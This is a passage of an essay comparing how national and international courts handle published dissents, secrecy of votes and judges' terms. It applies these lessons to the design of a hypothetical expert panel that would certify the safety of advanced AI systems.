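In 2012, Raffaelli found that seven of the 27 EU member states never let judges publish separate opinions: Austria, Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands. The other 20 allowed them, though in several, including Germany and Latvia, only constitutional judges could write them. The division doesn't follow legal tradition closely. Malta, which Raffaelli classes as a common-law system, is among the seven, while Spain, a traditional civil-law country, lets all its judges publish dissents.

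Two of the 20 had published dissents anonymously. Danish courts began including unsigned dissents in their judgments in the 1930s and added the judges' names from 1958. Greece's constitution makes the publication of dissents compulsory, but in 2012 its courts gave only the number of dissenters and their reasons. Unlike American judges, Greek judges couldn't keep a dissent to themselves, but their anonymity gave them more protection.

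None of the seven seems to have lifted its ban since then. Croatia, whose constitutional judges can publish separate opinions, joined the EU in 2013, and the United Kingdom left in 2020, so the totals would still be seven and 20. Ferioli's (2017) *La Dissenting Opinion nella giustizia costituzionale europea di matrice kelseniana* reports that most constitutional courts across Europe now allow separate opinions. The Loop's *The dilemma of dissent*, by a co-author of a study that found good reasons for courts to keep their splits hidden, still lists France and Austria among the countries whose courts do so.

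French politicians have returned to the question several times. Before Laurent Fabius became president of the Constitutional Council in 2016, he told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that he opposed publishing dissents. In 2018, the deputy Laurence Vichnievsky argued in *Amendement no CL1234* that a Council aspiring to become a true constitutional court should publish them, but she never moved the amendment. Another amendment in the Assemblée nationale cited the support of a working group on the future of French institutions. Its sponsors said members could publish opinions without breaking the secrecy of deliberation. Neither these amendments nor the 2023 bill became law.

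### Germany after 1970

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has worked both with and without dissenting opinions. Some of its designers wanted to allow dissents, but others worried that they would weaken a new court's authority, and the opponents won. Another attempt to allow dissents failed in 1960.

The judges then began to loosen the rule. In 1966, they split four to four over a government action against the news magazine *Der Spiegel*. Only a majority could declare the action unconstitutional, so it stood. Because neither side had a majority, neither side's reasons could be presented as the court's, and the judges included both sets of arguments in the judgment. They soon started to publish vote counts in some other cases. In 1968, according to the Yale Law School reader that contains Grimm's essay, a congress of German lawyers voted heavily in favour of allowing dissents in all courts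 of last resort. The judges of the five federal supreme courts opposed the idea by 158 votes to 65. Parliament compromised in 1970 by allowing dissents only in the Constitutional Court.

Its judges used the right often at first. Raffaelli counts 17 separate opinions for 72 judgments in the first year. By 2012, only about 6% of decisions had a separate opinion, usually on a divisive subject such as abortion or asylum. About 18% of UK Supreme Court judgments were not unanimous at that time.

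Grimm attributes Germany's low rate of dissent partly to habit and partly to the way the court works. One judge prepares a long memorandum, and the eight judges discuss the case at length and do change their minds. A judge who has won some concessions often lets the rest go. Grimm's predecessor, a highly respected judge, refused on principle to file dissents. The German experience counts against the fear that judges who are free to dissent will stop cooperating, and Raffaelli draws the same conclusion from studies of other courts that recently adopted the practice.

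The German figures also understate how often the judges disagree. When the court first ruled on abortion, two judges published a dissent, and Grimm assumed the vote was six to two until he joined the court and read in its files that it had been five to three. The third judge in the minority had not written anything. In other cases, judges offered not to write a dissent if the court would disclose the vote. If dissents were optional on a certifying panel, outsiders would also need the vote count, because a member who wrote nothing might still have disagreed.

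Grimm is clear that dissents have not generally damaged the court's reputation or public trust in it, the harm opponents most feared, although people sometimes attack a ruling because it divided the court. He doesn't claim that dissents increased that trust, which he considers hard to establish. Grimm is a former member judging his own court, so his opinion isn't decisive. But Gerd Roellecke, who in 2001 was much less friendly to separate opinions, agreed that they had caused no verifiable unrest. He thought they made almost no difference, good or bad, and compared them to the minimum weight rule for racing cars, which only makes the game harder.

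Roellecke expected published dissents to make a court more rigid over time, a harm that is easier to overlook than a loss of public trust. A judge who has published a dissent will seem fickle if he later changes his mind, so he tends to defend the same position in private, and his colleagues prepare for it. Schermers and Waelbroeck made a similar point about EU judges.

Secret votes could make it easier for scientists to change their minds when the evidence changes, as they are supposed to. But secrecy might not help much, because most leading AI researchers would already have published their views on superintelligence before joining a panel. Putting predictions in writing also has an advantage. Grimm noticed that in Germany a dissent is especially likely to become the majority view later when the ruling depended on assumptions about the future and the dissenter's turned out to be right.

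Philipp Mels, a German scholar who prefers the French practice, made a more political objection in 2003. If the dissenter is a distinguished lawyer appointed by the party now in power, the dissent can cast doubt on the ruling in a way that a vote count alone wouldn't. Mels thought judges should try to persuade their colleagues during deliberations, and that the public didn't need to hear objections that had failed to persuade the other judges.

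### Spain and the former communist countries

Germany's court had almost twenty years to build up its authority before it published dissents, so its experience can't show that a new court could safely do the same. Spain's experience is more relevant because its 1978 constitution gave the judges of the new Constitutional Court the right to dissent from the start. The drafters adopted the provision unanimously, as a guarantee of transparency and a limit on the majority's power. Ordinary judges could record a dissent only in a secret register until 1985, when they got the same right.

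In Raffaelli's figures for the Spanish court, 841 of 19,900 decisions between 1980 and 2008, or about 4%, had a separate opinion. This overall rate is low because most of the decisions were not full judgments. Of the 6,418 that were, 817 had a separate opinion, or about 13%, and the yearly rate was between 16% and 20% from 2004. Only 24 of the remaining 13,500 or so decisions had one.

Raffaelli cites scholars who say that dissents have not harmed the Spanish court's credibility or authority, although they have sometimes helped the media turn a case into a political fight. The court's presidents usually write no separate opinions while in office, even if they wrote them before. Spain also requires dissenters to sign the court's judgment, so signing it means accepting the result, not necessarily agreeing with it.

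Most of the constitutional courts that Central and Eastern European countries set up around the end of communism allowed dissents early on, even though they had not yet built up much authority. Hungary's court began work in 1990 on the German model, and Bulgaria's followed in 1991. Bulgaria sensibly bars separate opinions on decisions taken by secret ballot, such as those on a judge's immunity or the impeachment of the president.

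The countries that began with secrecy later gave it up. Romania first copied France and Italy, then changed its rules. Lithuania banned dissents in its Constitutional Court in 1993, perhaps because lawmakers feared that a divided court couldn't resist public pressure, and lifted the ban in 2008. In Slovakia, the court refused to let a judge who strongly opposed a controversial decision publish his dissent, so he criticized the decision in a law journal. The ban kept his objection out of the official record, but other lawyers could still read it. The court has allowed dissents since August 2000. A scientist on a certifying panel who believed that an AI system could kill large numbers of people would have a much stronger motive to publish an objection elsewhere.

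These courts have suffered some of the harm that Luchaire predicted. Scholars report that Hungarian dissents reflect the dissenting judges' political and ideological views, which is close to his worry about credibility. They also report that the dissents often influenced the court's later rulings, though the judges never cited them. Overall, the evidence indicates that publishing dissents didn't stop these courts from functioning or their judges from cooperating. It can't show how much the public would have trusted the courts if dissents had stayed secret, since no country ran both systems at once.

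### Ireland's one-judgment rule

Ireland, a common-law country, had a partial version of this rule. Its Supreme Court judges could write separately in ordinary cases, but the court had to give a single judgment when it ruled on whether a law complied with the constitution. No judge could publish another opinion, "nor shall the existence of any such other opinion be disclosed". The court took this to cover only laws passed since the constitution came into force in 1937, so judges could still publish dissents about older laws.

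Judges trained to write separately could evidently work under the ban on dissents, so the ban doesn't depend on a civil-law education. But according to Raffaelli, Irish scholars made the familiar criticism that the lack of dissents made constitutional interpretation more restrictive and held back its development.

In October 2013, Irish voters approved the Thirty-third Amendment, which created a Court of Appeal and removed the one-judgment rule from ordinary constitutional cases. The rule now applies only when the president, before signing a bill, asks the Supreme Court whether it is constitutional.

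That remaining use is special because, under another provision of the constitution, no court can ever question the validity of a law whose bill the court has approved in this way. A dissent could only cast doubt on a law that everyone had to keep obeying. It couldn't do what Hughes hoped for, because no later court would have the power to correct the error.

A certification could be just as final if the system it allowed turned out to be impossible to shut down. But until someone built the system, the company, its investors and the government could still read a dissent and decide to wait.

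## Separate opinions at international courts and pressure on judges

Most international courts let judges publish dissents, although governments choose the judges and often appear before them as parties. The founders of most of the main courts chose to allow published dissents despite the risk, which worried Azizi, that governments would punish judges for their votes.

### How the rules came about

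The Permanent Court of International Justice, set up under the League of Nations, began work in The Hague in 1922. The jurists who drafted its Statute in 1920 wanted to let outvoted judges record that they disagreed, but not why. The League changed the draft to let them give their reasons. One argument for this was that countries with very different legal traditions would trust the court more if they could see that a judge had spoken for their own. In 1922 the judges extended the right to advisory opinions, which answer a legal question without deciding a dispute, although the Statute gave them no clear basis for this.

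The International Court of Justice replaced the Permanent Court after the Second World War and kept its practice of allowing separate opinions. Under Article 57 of its Statute, when the judges disagree about all or part of a judgment, any of them may attach a separate opinion. Deliberations are secret, and for some decades a dissenter who wrote no opinion could also stay anonymous because the court published only the vote count. In a 1960 advisory opinion about a shipping-safety committee, the court voted nine to five, and only two of the five dissenters identified themselves. Since 1978 the court has named the judges on each side.

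The judges see one another's objections well before publication. After the hearing, each judge circulates a written note with a provisional view. They then speak in reverse order of seniority, the opposite of the US Supreme Court's practice, so a junior judge doesn't have to begin by contradicting the president of the court. A small committee drafts the judgment, and judges who plan to write separately circulate their own drafts while the judgment can still change.

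European governments largely copied these rules when they created the European Court of Human Rights, which mainly hears individuals' complaints against governments. An early draft of its founding convention was openly modelled on the older court's Statute. Any judge can attach a separate opinion to a judgment, but not to a decision on whether a complaint is admissible. Judges dissent more often in the Grand Chamber, where seventeen of them hear exceptional cases, than in the ordinary chambers of seven.

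The World Trade Organization (WTO) took a middle course with its Appellate Body, which governments set up in 1995 to hear appeals in trade disputes. Three of its seven members sat on each appeal. They could disagree in the published report, but WTO rules required individual opinions to be anonymous, and the members adopted their own rule to make every effort to reach consensus. In a 2005 case about American cotton subsidies, one of the three anonymously set out a different view on one issue.

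### The Nuclear Weapons opinion

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court's 1996 advisory opinion is probably the closest judges have come to ruling on a technology that could destroy civilization. The judges were deciding law, not fact, but like a certifying panel they had to give one collective answer on a subject that deeply divided them.

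Fourteen judges took part, because one of the usual fifteen had died. They voted separately on each part of the answer. They agreed unanimously that no rule specifically authorises nuclear weapons, and that any use must respect the UN Charter's limits on force and the law of armed conflict. By eleven votes to three, they found that no rule bans the weapons comprehensively. They also agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and conclude those negotiations.

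In the hardest paragraph, the court said that using nuclear weapons "would generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but that it could not definitively conclude whether their use would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with the survival of a state at stake. The judges voted on both statements together and split seven to seven. The Statute gives the president a casting vote in a tie, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria, who had already voted for the paragraph, used his to adopt it as the court's answer.

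All fourteen judges attached a statement of some kind, and six of these were dissents. The statements show that the seven-to-seven vote was nothing like a split between judges who opposed nuclear weapons and judges who were willing to tolerate them, though someone who saw only the paragraph and the count might assume so.

The seven judges who voted no had conflicting reasons. Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka thought the use of nuclear weapons was illegal in all circumstances, so he found the paragraph too lenient. Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone and Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana also thought the court had been too permissive, and all three had voted against the finding that no comprehensive ban exists. Stephen Schwebel of the United States believed some uses could be lawful, and was appalled that the court had no answer to the most important question before it. Gilbert Guillaume of France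 thought the law could not deny a state the means of saving itself, and wanted the court to say so more clearly. Rosalyn Higgins of the United Kingdom objected that judges may not decline to answer because the law is unclear, and that the court hadn't explained why it used the word "generally". Shigeru Oda of Japan thought the court should never have accepted the request.

The judges who voted yes also disagreed with each other. Bedjaoui called nuclear weapons the ultimate evil and warned readers not to treat the second half of the paragraph as a half-open door. Carl-August Fleischhauer of Germany voted with him but thought a state might lawfully use the weapons as a last resort.

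The opinions also complicate any explanation based on nationality. All five officially recognised nuclear powers had a judge on the bench. The American, British and French judges voted no, while the Russian and Chinese judges voted yes. A wish to protect their countries' arsenals from the word "generally" might explain the votes of Schwebel and Guillaume, but it fits Higgins's argument about the duty to answer less well. It can't explain why the three strongest opponents of nuclear weapons also voted no.

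Here the president's casting vote produced a statement of uncertainty. If a certifying panel split seven to seven and its chair broke the tie in favour of certification, an equally divided panel would lift a ban. The panel's founders would have to decide in advance what a tie means and whether the panel may answer "we cannot tell".

### The judicial trilemma

A government can punish a judge for a vote only if it knows how the judge voted and has some power over the judge's future. In 2017 the law professor Jeffrey Dunoff and the political scientist Mark Pollack used this observation to build a theory of court design called the "judicial trilemma". They argued that a court can maximise at most two of three values.

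*Independence* is judges' freedom to decide on the law and the facts without outside pressure. *Accountability*, in the theory's narrow sense, means that governments can check an individual judge, mainly by refusing another term. *Transparency* means that outsiders can identify each judge's position, usually from votes and separate opinions. If judges want reappointment and their votes are public, a government can reward or punish them, so independence is at risk. The founders of a court can reduce that risk by hiding the votes, which gives up transparency, or by abolishing reappointment, which gives up accountability.

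| Court | Term of office | Individual opinions | Value that gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice | Six years, renewable | None published | Transparency |
| European Court of Human Rights (since 2010) | Nine years, not renewable | Signed | Accountability |
| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Signed | Independence |
| WTO Appellate Body | Four years, renewable once | Anonymous | Transparency |

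Judges at the European Court of Human Rights could sign dissents throughout several changes to their terms. They served renewable nine-year terms until 1998, then renewable six-year terms until 2010, when the court moved to a single nine-year term. In 1997 the Bulgarian judge joined a unanimous ruling against Bulgaria, the court's first decision in a case from any of its new members in Central and Eastern Europe. The following year, his government declined to renominate him. Governments can have other reasons for replacing a judge, so the timing alone does not prove that the ruling was the cause, but other judges would have noticed it.

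At the International Court of Justice, judges who want a second term must win elections in both the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, and they have little chance without their own government's support. Most of the judges Dunoff and Pollack interviewed would not concede that they thought about re-election. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British judge who sat on the court from 1960 to 1973, and an anonymous former president were more open about the pressure. The other judges' denials are weak evidence, since a judge who admitted to changing votes to win a second term would be confessing to misconduct. Dunoff and Pollack claim only that renewable terms and public judicial votes together threaten judges' independence, and that judges recognise this threat and try to resist it.

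### The blocked reappointment of Seung Wha Chang

Members of the Appellate Body should have been fairly safe by this reasoning, because their individual opinions were anonymous. They served four years, and could serve four more if no WTO government objected. In May 2016 the United States objected to a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean jurist, and publicly linked its decision to four appeals he had decided with two other members.

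Anonymity did not protect Chang, because the United States held him responsible for the work of his group of three. It may even have hurt him, since he had no signed dissent to point to if he had privately opposed some of the reasoning. American officials also looked at his conduct during hearings. But a former member told Dunoff and Pollack that members prepare questions beforehand and divide them up, so a question may not reflect the views of the person who asks it.

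Charnovitz (2016), in *The Obama Administration's Attack on Appellate Body Independence*, called the decision a "hostile act" and a threat to any WTO judge whose opinions annoy American trade officials. Many other governments also criticised it, and serving and former members of the Appellate Body sent letters about it to the diplomat in charge of the process.

Another member had similar trouble before Chang. Hillman (2017), in *Independence at the Top of the Triangle*, recalls the end of her own first term as the American member in 2011. According to trade press reports, US officials thought she had not been aggressive enough in issuing dissents in cases about trade remedies, such as extra duties on a surge of imports. She points out that she had sat on only one direct challenge to the American use of these remedies, about Chinese tyres, and that the United States won it.

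Her story shows that a government may want either more dissents or fewer. On a bench of three, the government can often guess who wrote an anonymous dissent, so a member who hopes for another term could use one to signal loyalty.

The United States later blocked all new appointments, and by December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few members to hear an appeal. American officials objected to the body's work as well as to particular judges. Hillman accepts that some other governments shared their concern about reports that contained too much rhetoric and too little reasoning, and that addressed points nobody had raised on appeal. Van Damme (2017), in *Application of the Judicial Trilemma to the WTO Dispute Settlement System*, explains that a minority of WTO members regard the Appellate Body as their agent, without all the powers of an international court. A government that takes this view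 would consider it a proper use of the reappointment process to refuse a second term to a judge who has exceeded the role.

### Objections to the trilemma

Hillman agrees with Dunoff and Pollack that independence matters most, but she thinks they measure the other two values too crudely. They treat a judge who needs reappointment as accountable without settling who the judge is accountable to. At the WTO, a judge seeking a second term didn't need a formal renomination from their home government, and any government could object. She argues that the more governments a judge answers to in roughly equal measure, the less any one of them threatens the judge's independence. That seems right where a majority decides, but it works badly where everyone must agree, as at the WTO, because a judge has to avoid offending any government that might use its veto.

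Hillman also thinks a court that regularly issues anonymous dissents should count as transparent, because it publishes its members' reasons and readers can judge those without knowing who wrote them. Dunoff and Pollack's trilemma classes such a court as opaque because it defines transparency by whether outsiders can identify each judge's position.

Hillman lists other influences that the model leaves out. The Appellate Body had 90 days to decide an appeal and produce the report in three languages, which left little time for long dissents. At the European Court of Human Rights, the complainant is usually an individual, who has far less power over a judge than a government. Some courts value agreement so highly that their judges seldom dissent, even when they have the right to.

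Latin American history suggests a more troubling objection, that secure terms can provoke governments into attacking the whole court. Ecuador's constitution gave its Supreme Court justices life tenure, yet politicians appointed or dissolved three Supreme Courts between 1998 and 2005. One of these purges began with the actions of a single judge. The government had no way to remove that judge individually, which gave it more reason to remove the whole court. Costa Rica's constitutional judges, by contrast, serve renewable eight-year terms, publish their positions, and are among the most independent in the region. They keep their posts unless a majority of legislators votes them out, and no party has had enough votes to do this alone.

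Anonymity has failed under pressure too. From 1992 to 1997, Peru tried terrorism cases before "faceless" judges, whose identities it hid to protect them from revenge. The Shining Path guerrillas responded by attacking any judges and prosecutors, and people in the courts began leaking the faceless judges' names to protect themselves. A certifying panel is unlikely to face guerrillas, but enormous sums and perhaps national security would depend on its vote, so many people would have a reason to find out how each member voted.

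Publishing dissents does not guarantee honesty either. Three Venezuelan judges who had lost their posts argued before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that colleagues had dissented from every important decision against Hugo Chávez's government to show their loyalty, and had kept or improved their jobs as a result. If they were right, the public could learn very little about the law from those dissents.

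Hillman proposes giving judges longer, non-renewable terms and giving governments other ways to correct a court. WTO members can already adopt a binding interpretation of a trade rule when they think the judges have misread it, so they could change the law without removing a judge. This remedy doesn't transfer well to a safety panel, because a government can't correct a mistaken prediction about an AI system by reinterpreting a rule.

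### Votes for the home country

A judge may side with a government even without fear of losing the job. Raffaelli notes that states tend to choose people they know to be loyal or cautious. The International Court of Justice makes some allowance for this by letting a state with no judge of its nationality on the bench appoint a judge ad hoc for the case. Otherwise, states might not trust a court made up entirely of foreigners.

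In the studies that Raffaelli cites, national judges at that court voted for their own state in about 76% to 86% of cases, and judges ad hoc did so even more often. These figures don't show how much of this support came from loyalty, since a state sometimes has the better case and other judges vote for it too. In regression analyses, which can separate some of these influences, a judge is still significantly more likely to support the side that appointed them. The evidence is strong for states that bring cases and weaker for states that defend them. Judges also favour a defending state that shares their country's main language. Fear of losing a post can hardly explain that, so culture probably matters as well.

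The pattern at the European Court of Human Rights is much weaker. Voeten (2008), in *The Impartiality of International Judges*, studied judgments from 1960 to 2006 that the court had classed as important. When the majority found that a state had violated someone's rights, the judge from that state dissented in its favour in 16% of cases, compared with 8% for judges from other countries.

This comparison is fairer than the raw figures from The Hague, because the 8% is how often a judge with no national tie disagreed with the majority in the same direction. Loyalty may not explain all of the remaining gap. A Portuguese judge is likely to know more than a Norwegian one about why a Portuguese law exists, and may therefore find the government's explanation more convincing. Raffaelli concludes that the case for protecting international judges with secret votes looks strong in theory but may matter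 less in practice than people expect.

The most lopsided figures come from investment arbitration, where a foreign company sues a state before three arbitrators. Normally each side appoints one, and the third presides. In a 2010 essay, Albert Jan van den Berg, a prominent arbitrator, counted 34 dissents in about 150 decisions, nearly all by the arbitrator whom the losing side had appointed.

Some imbalance is inevitable, because a side can lose only if at least two of the three arbitrators vote against it, and the one it picked for having sympathetic views is the most likely to dissent. An honest arbitrator with strong opinions about investors' rights would have the same record of dissents as a dishonest one. But arbitrators have no fixed term and need a new appointment for every case, so those who want more work have a reason to please the kind of client that hires them. Outsiders can't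 tell honest dissents from dishonest ones and may ignore both. If an AI company could choose a member of the panel certifying its system, other people would probably treat that member's vote the same way.

### Three courts compared

*The Road Not Taken* (Dunoff and Pollack, 2022) tests the usual claims about dissent by comparing the International Court of Justice, the European Court of Human Rights and the EU Court of Justice. Dunoff and Pollack combined case studies with court documents and interviews, including with eight current or former judges from each of the two European courts. They use "dissent" for every kind of separate opinion, including concurrences. They define a court's legitimacy as whether people believe it has the right to rule, whatever its legal merits.

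To see whether dissents damage legitimacy, they looked for cases where the damage should have been easiest to find, such as the *South West Africa* litigation. Ethiopia and Liberia had sued South Africa over its rule of what is now Namibia, where it was imposing apartheid. In 1962 the court ruled eight to seven that it could hear the case. In 1966 a somewhat different bench split seven to seven, and the president, Sir Percy Spender of Australia, used his casting vote to dismiss the claims on the ground that the two countries had no legal interest of their own in the matter.

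All seven dissenters published opinions. The American judge, Philip Jessup, wrote that the judgment was completely unfounded in law. The political reaction was fierce. Spender did not stand for re-election, and anger at him was enough to defeat the respected lawyer Australia nominated in his place. Governments submitted only one new case to the court between 1963 and 1970.

Newly independent countries would surely have been enraged even if the dismissal had been unanimous. They had waited years for a ruling on apartheid, and the court had dismissed the case on a point that many thought it had settled in 1962. The way the judges divided also mattered. Spender's side consisted of five Europeans, an Australian and the judge whom South Africa had appointed. The other side included every judge from Asia and Latin America, both black African judges, and the American and Soviet judges. *South West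 Africa* fits well with Dunoff and Pollack's conclusion that dissents as such have little systematic effect on an international court's legitimacy, and that the real danger comes from patterns of dissent that suggest bias.

The case also shows that visible votes can hurt individuals. Because all the dissenters had written opinions, anyone could work out who had formed the majority, and everyone knew who had cast the deciding vote. Secret votes might have protected the Australian candidate, though they would not have saved the court's reputation.

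The second case concerned John Hirst, a British prisoner convicted of manslaughter, who challenged the United Kingdom's ban on voting by prisoners. In October 2005 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by twelve votes to five that a blanket ban violated the right to free elections. The dissenters, who included the court's president, Luzius Wildhaber, warned that judges should not take on the work of legislators. The court's British critics were making a similar argument, so the case is a good test of whether newspapers and politicians use dissents to attack a court.

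Dunoff and Pollack collected press articles published about the ruling during the rest of that month. After removing duplicates and very short items, they had 28 articles, 25 of them from British publications. Four were hostile editorials, one was a supportive editorial, and the others were news reports. They recorded whether each article mentioned the divided vote or the dissent, and whether anyone in it used the vote or the dissent to attack the ruling or the court. They also checked the academic literature, where some articles about the case never mentioned the dissent and another mentioned the vote only once. They repeated the press analysis with 39 items on a 2014 judgment that upheld France's ban on face veils over the dissent of two judges. Their conclusion about legitimacy covers these cases too.

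Less than four weeks of press coverage can't settle the matter. The British argument about prisoners' votes went on for more than a decade, and a minister's lawyers could use a dissent long after journalists had lost interest in it. Press coverage also doesn't show whether governments are slower to obey divided rulings. The finding may not extend to international criminal courts, which are more fragile and where the evidence suggests that separate opinions do reduce legitimacy. But the EU Court publishes no dissents and has still faced serious opposition, including from courts and officials in West Germany, so issuing a single opinion is not enough to make people accept a ruling.

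Dunoff and Pollack argue that whether dissents protect judges or expose them to pressure depends on the length of a judge's term and whether it is renewable. A signed dissent carries little risk for a judge with one long term, but much more for a judge who will need government support for reappointment in two years. This helps explain why EU judges link their secrecy rule to their renewable six-year terms. In 1995 the EU Court told governments that it would not object to longer, non-renewable appointments, but the governments kept the existing terms.

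The comparison supports one argument for dissents, that they help the law develop. But Dunoff and Pollack found little evidence that dissents at these courts later become majority rulings, so the benefit must come mostly in other ways, such as clarifying what the majority decided.

The finding about terms suggests that members of a certifying panel should serve a single long term if they are to sign their dissents. Their next job would still be a concern, as it was for several judges at the European Court of Human Rights who spoke to Dunoff and Pollack, even though those judges welcomed their single nine-year term. A generous pension would help, though founders don't always want to pay for one. In 2001, for example, WTO members turned down a proposal to give the Appellate Body's seven members full-time salaries and pensions.

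## Whether the right to dissent improves the ruling

Ginsburg and Scalia argued that a draft dissent improves the majority opinion, because the majority has to answer a critic who has read the same files. Luchaire argued that a judge who can write separately saves her best argument for her own opinion and stops helping with the shared text.

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, leans towards allowing dissenting opinions. I-CONnect's *Dissenting from the Venice Commission on Dissenting Opinions* quotes the Commission's view that separate opinions can show that a court has dealt with counterarguments, and that they provide "a benchmark against which the majority's decision can be evaluated". But a benchmark mainly helps readers judge a ruling and may not improve the ruling itself.

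Both effects could occur in the same court, or even the same case, and nobody has measured directly which is larger. Researchers have instead studied when judges dissent, how long their opinions are and how often they change their votes.

### Dissent aversion

Judges have to write majority opinions as part of their job, but dissenting is optional and takes extra work. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) starts from this fact. The paper, co-written by a federal appeals judge (Posner), assumes that American federal judges, who have life tenure, care about their free time and reputation as well as their views on law and policy. On these assumptions, a judge who disagrees with the majority will dissent only if the expected benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

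Writing a dissent takes hours and can annoy colleagues. The majority's author usually has to revise the opinion to answer the dissent, may resent the criticism, and may be harder to persuade in later cases. Epstein and colleagues call this loss of goodwill a "collegiality cost". In return, the dissenting judge may influence later law, gain a better reputation and have the satisfaction of speaking their mind. The influence is usually small because later judges rarely cite dissents. A dissent in an appeals court may also attract the Supreme Court's attention. The Supreme Court agreed to hear 1.7% of cases without a dissent below and 9.0% of cases with one, though other differences between the cases may explain part of the gap.

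When the costs are greater, a judge may join a ruling she thinks is wrong. This is *dissent aversion*.

The model also offers a less flattering explanation than Ginsburg's of how a threat to dissent can change a ruling. Suppose two judges on a panel of three mildly prefer to uphold a decision, while the third feels strongly that it should be overturned. Because the third judge is clearly willing to put in the time to write a dissent, one of the others may decide that the case isn't worth a quarrel and switch, or the two may keep the result but narrow their reasoning to win the third vote. In both cases, strength of feeling has changed the ruling, and the person with the strongest feelings isn't always right. A member of a certifying panel might refuse to give in because they have found a fatal flaw in the system, or because they have spent ten years promoting it.

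Epstein and colleagues think the threat of dissent works best when the dissenter can show that the majority has distorted the facts or the precedents. The majority will then usually compromise or give way, so published dissents tend to come from judges who lacked such proof. If so, published dissents are a poor sample of what the right to dissent achieves, because its biggest successes are never published as dissents. The argument depends on the majority recognising its mistake when a colleague points it out. A judge can look up a misquoted precedent in a few minutes, but experts who disagree about how an untested AI system will behave may have nothing comparable to look up.

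### Longer majority opinions

Epstein and colleagues tested their model on 446 Supreme Court opinions, from the terms that began in 1963, 1980 and 1990, and on a random sample of 1,025 published appeals court opinions from 1989–1991. At least one justice dissented in about 62% of Supreme Court cases between 1952 and 2008, compared with 2.6% of all appeals court cases decided on the merits and 7.8% of the published opinions in the sample. That sample had only 80 dissents, so in *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013) also used 422 from a second database.

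If a dissent makes the majority work harder, the majority opinion should be longer. In Supreme Court cases with oral argument and a signed opinion, majority opinions averaged 4,308 words with no dissenting opinion, 5,041 with one, and 6,177 with two or more. But important cases tend to have both long opinions and dissents, so Epstein and colleagues ran a regression that also accounted for the case's subject, term, and importance as measured by later citations.

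In that analysis, a single dissent added about 1,000 words to the majority opinion if the majority mentioned it. If the majority didn't mention it, the difference was only 277 words and not statistically significant. Two or more dissents added about 1,360 words even when the majority ignored them, and roughly 2,080 when it mentioned them.

Majority opinions in the appeals courts were 41% longer when a judge dissented, a difference of about 1,380 words. The gap stayed almost exactly the same after adjustments for caseload, the type of case and whether the court had reversed the decision below. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of about 20%, which doesn't match its own data.)

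Epstein and colleagues use these extra words as a rough measure of the work a dissent causes, which seems reasonable, but the words are weak evidence of better reasoning. An opinion can improve by getting shorter, as when a judge deletes a bad paragraph after reading a draft dissent. Three added pages of rebuttal may improve nothing, and they give the lower courts that Kiefel worries about more to read. In the Supreme Court figures for single dissents, most of the extra length appears only when the majority openly argues back, so it looks more like rebuttal than correction. A better test would be to give lawyers the majority's drafts from before and after the dissent circulated, without saying which was which, and ask which was better reasoned.

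### How much disagreement silence can hide

Epstein and colleagues also offer a simple formula for how often a panel will produce a dissent. A panel has *n* judges. Each has the same probability, *p*, of favouring the appellant (the side appealing), and each makes up their mind independently. The probability that they all favour the appellant is *pⁿ*, and the probability that they all favour the other side is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. In every other case, at least one judge disagrees with the rest. If *d* is the share of those disagreements that lead to a dissent, then:

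P(dissent) = *d* × [1 − *pⁿ* − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*]

Suppose each member of a panel of nine independently has a 90% chance of favouring the appellant, and only one disagreement in ten leads to a published dissent. The probability that all nine favour the appellant is 0.9⁹, or about 0.387, and the probability that all nine favour the other side is one in a billion. In 1,000 rulings, the members would therefore agree about 387 times and disagree about 613 times, but they would publish a dissent in only about 61 cases. Of the 939 or so rulings without a dissent, the members would have disagreed in about 552, or 59%.

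The result depends heavily on how willing the members are to dissent. This table keeps the same nine members and changes only *d*.

| Share of disagreements that lead to a dissent | Rulings with a dissent | Share of the other rulings that hide a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 59% |
| 25% | 15% | 54% |
| 50% | 31% | 44% |
| 90% | 55% | 14% |
| 100% | 61% | 0% |

The formula assumes the losing side makes a single decision about whether to dissent, although four outvoted members could each write an opinion. This makes little difference. If each outvoted member independently had a 10% chance of dissenting, dissents would appear in 8.6% of rulings, and 58% of the remaining rulings would still involve an undisclosed disagreement. The assumption that members reach their views independently matters more. Experts who have read the same papers and trained in the same few departments will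 often be right or wrong together, so a real panel would probably split less often than the formula predicts and have fewer undisclosed disagreements. The 59% is an illustration, not an estimate for any actual court.

An outsider also can't work out how much disagreement is hidden from the dissent rate alone. Suppose each member of another nine-member panel has a 99.3% chance of favouring the appellant, and the panel publishes a dissent whenever anyone disagrees. Dissents would again appear in about 6% of its rulings, but the other 94% would be truly unanimous. The two panels would have the same public record. To tell them apart, an outsider would have to see the private votes or know how much members suffer for dissenting. If they suffer a lot, an absence of dissents is very weak evidence that they agree. A unanimous certification would be much more reassuring from scientists who could safely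 object than from scientists who expected to need a job at the company they were judging.

Dissent aversion can also distort votes. In another calculation, Epstein and colleagues imagine an appeals court with ten judges appointed by Republican presidents and two by Democratic ones, who sit in random panels of three. A Democratic appointee who would vote for the conservative side in 30% of cases if she followed her own views, but who never dissents, ends up voting for it in about 63%.

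They use their formula to argue that appeals judges are more averse to dissent than Supreme Court justices. With *d* held constant, moving from three judges to nine at most roughly doubles the chance of a dissent, yet the Supreme Court's dissent rate is at least seven times the rate in published appeals court opinions. But under the same formula, differences in case difficulty could also explain the gap. If appeals judges each had a 97.3% chance of favouring the same side in their more routine cases, and the justices each had a 90% chance in the hard cases they choose to hear, dissents would appear in about 8% of appeals cases and 61% of Supreme Court cases without any dissent aversion. Comparing the Supreme Court only with published appeals court opinions, which usually concern harder cases, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

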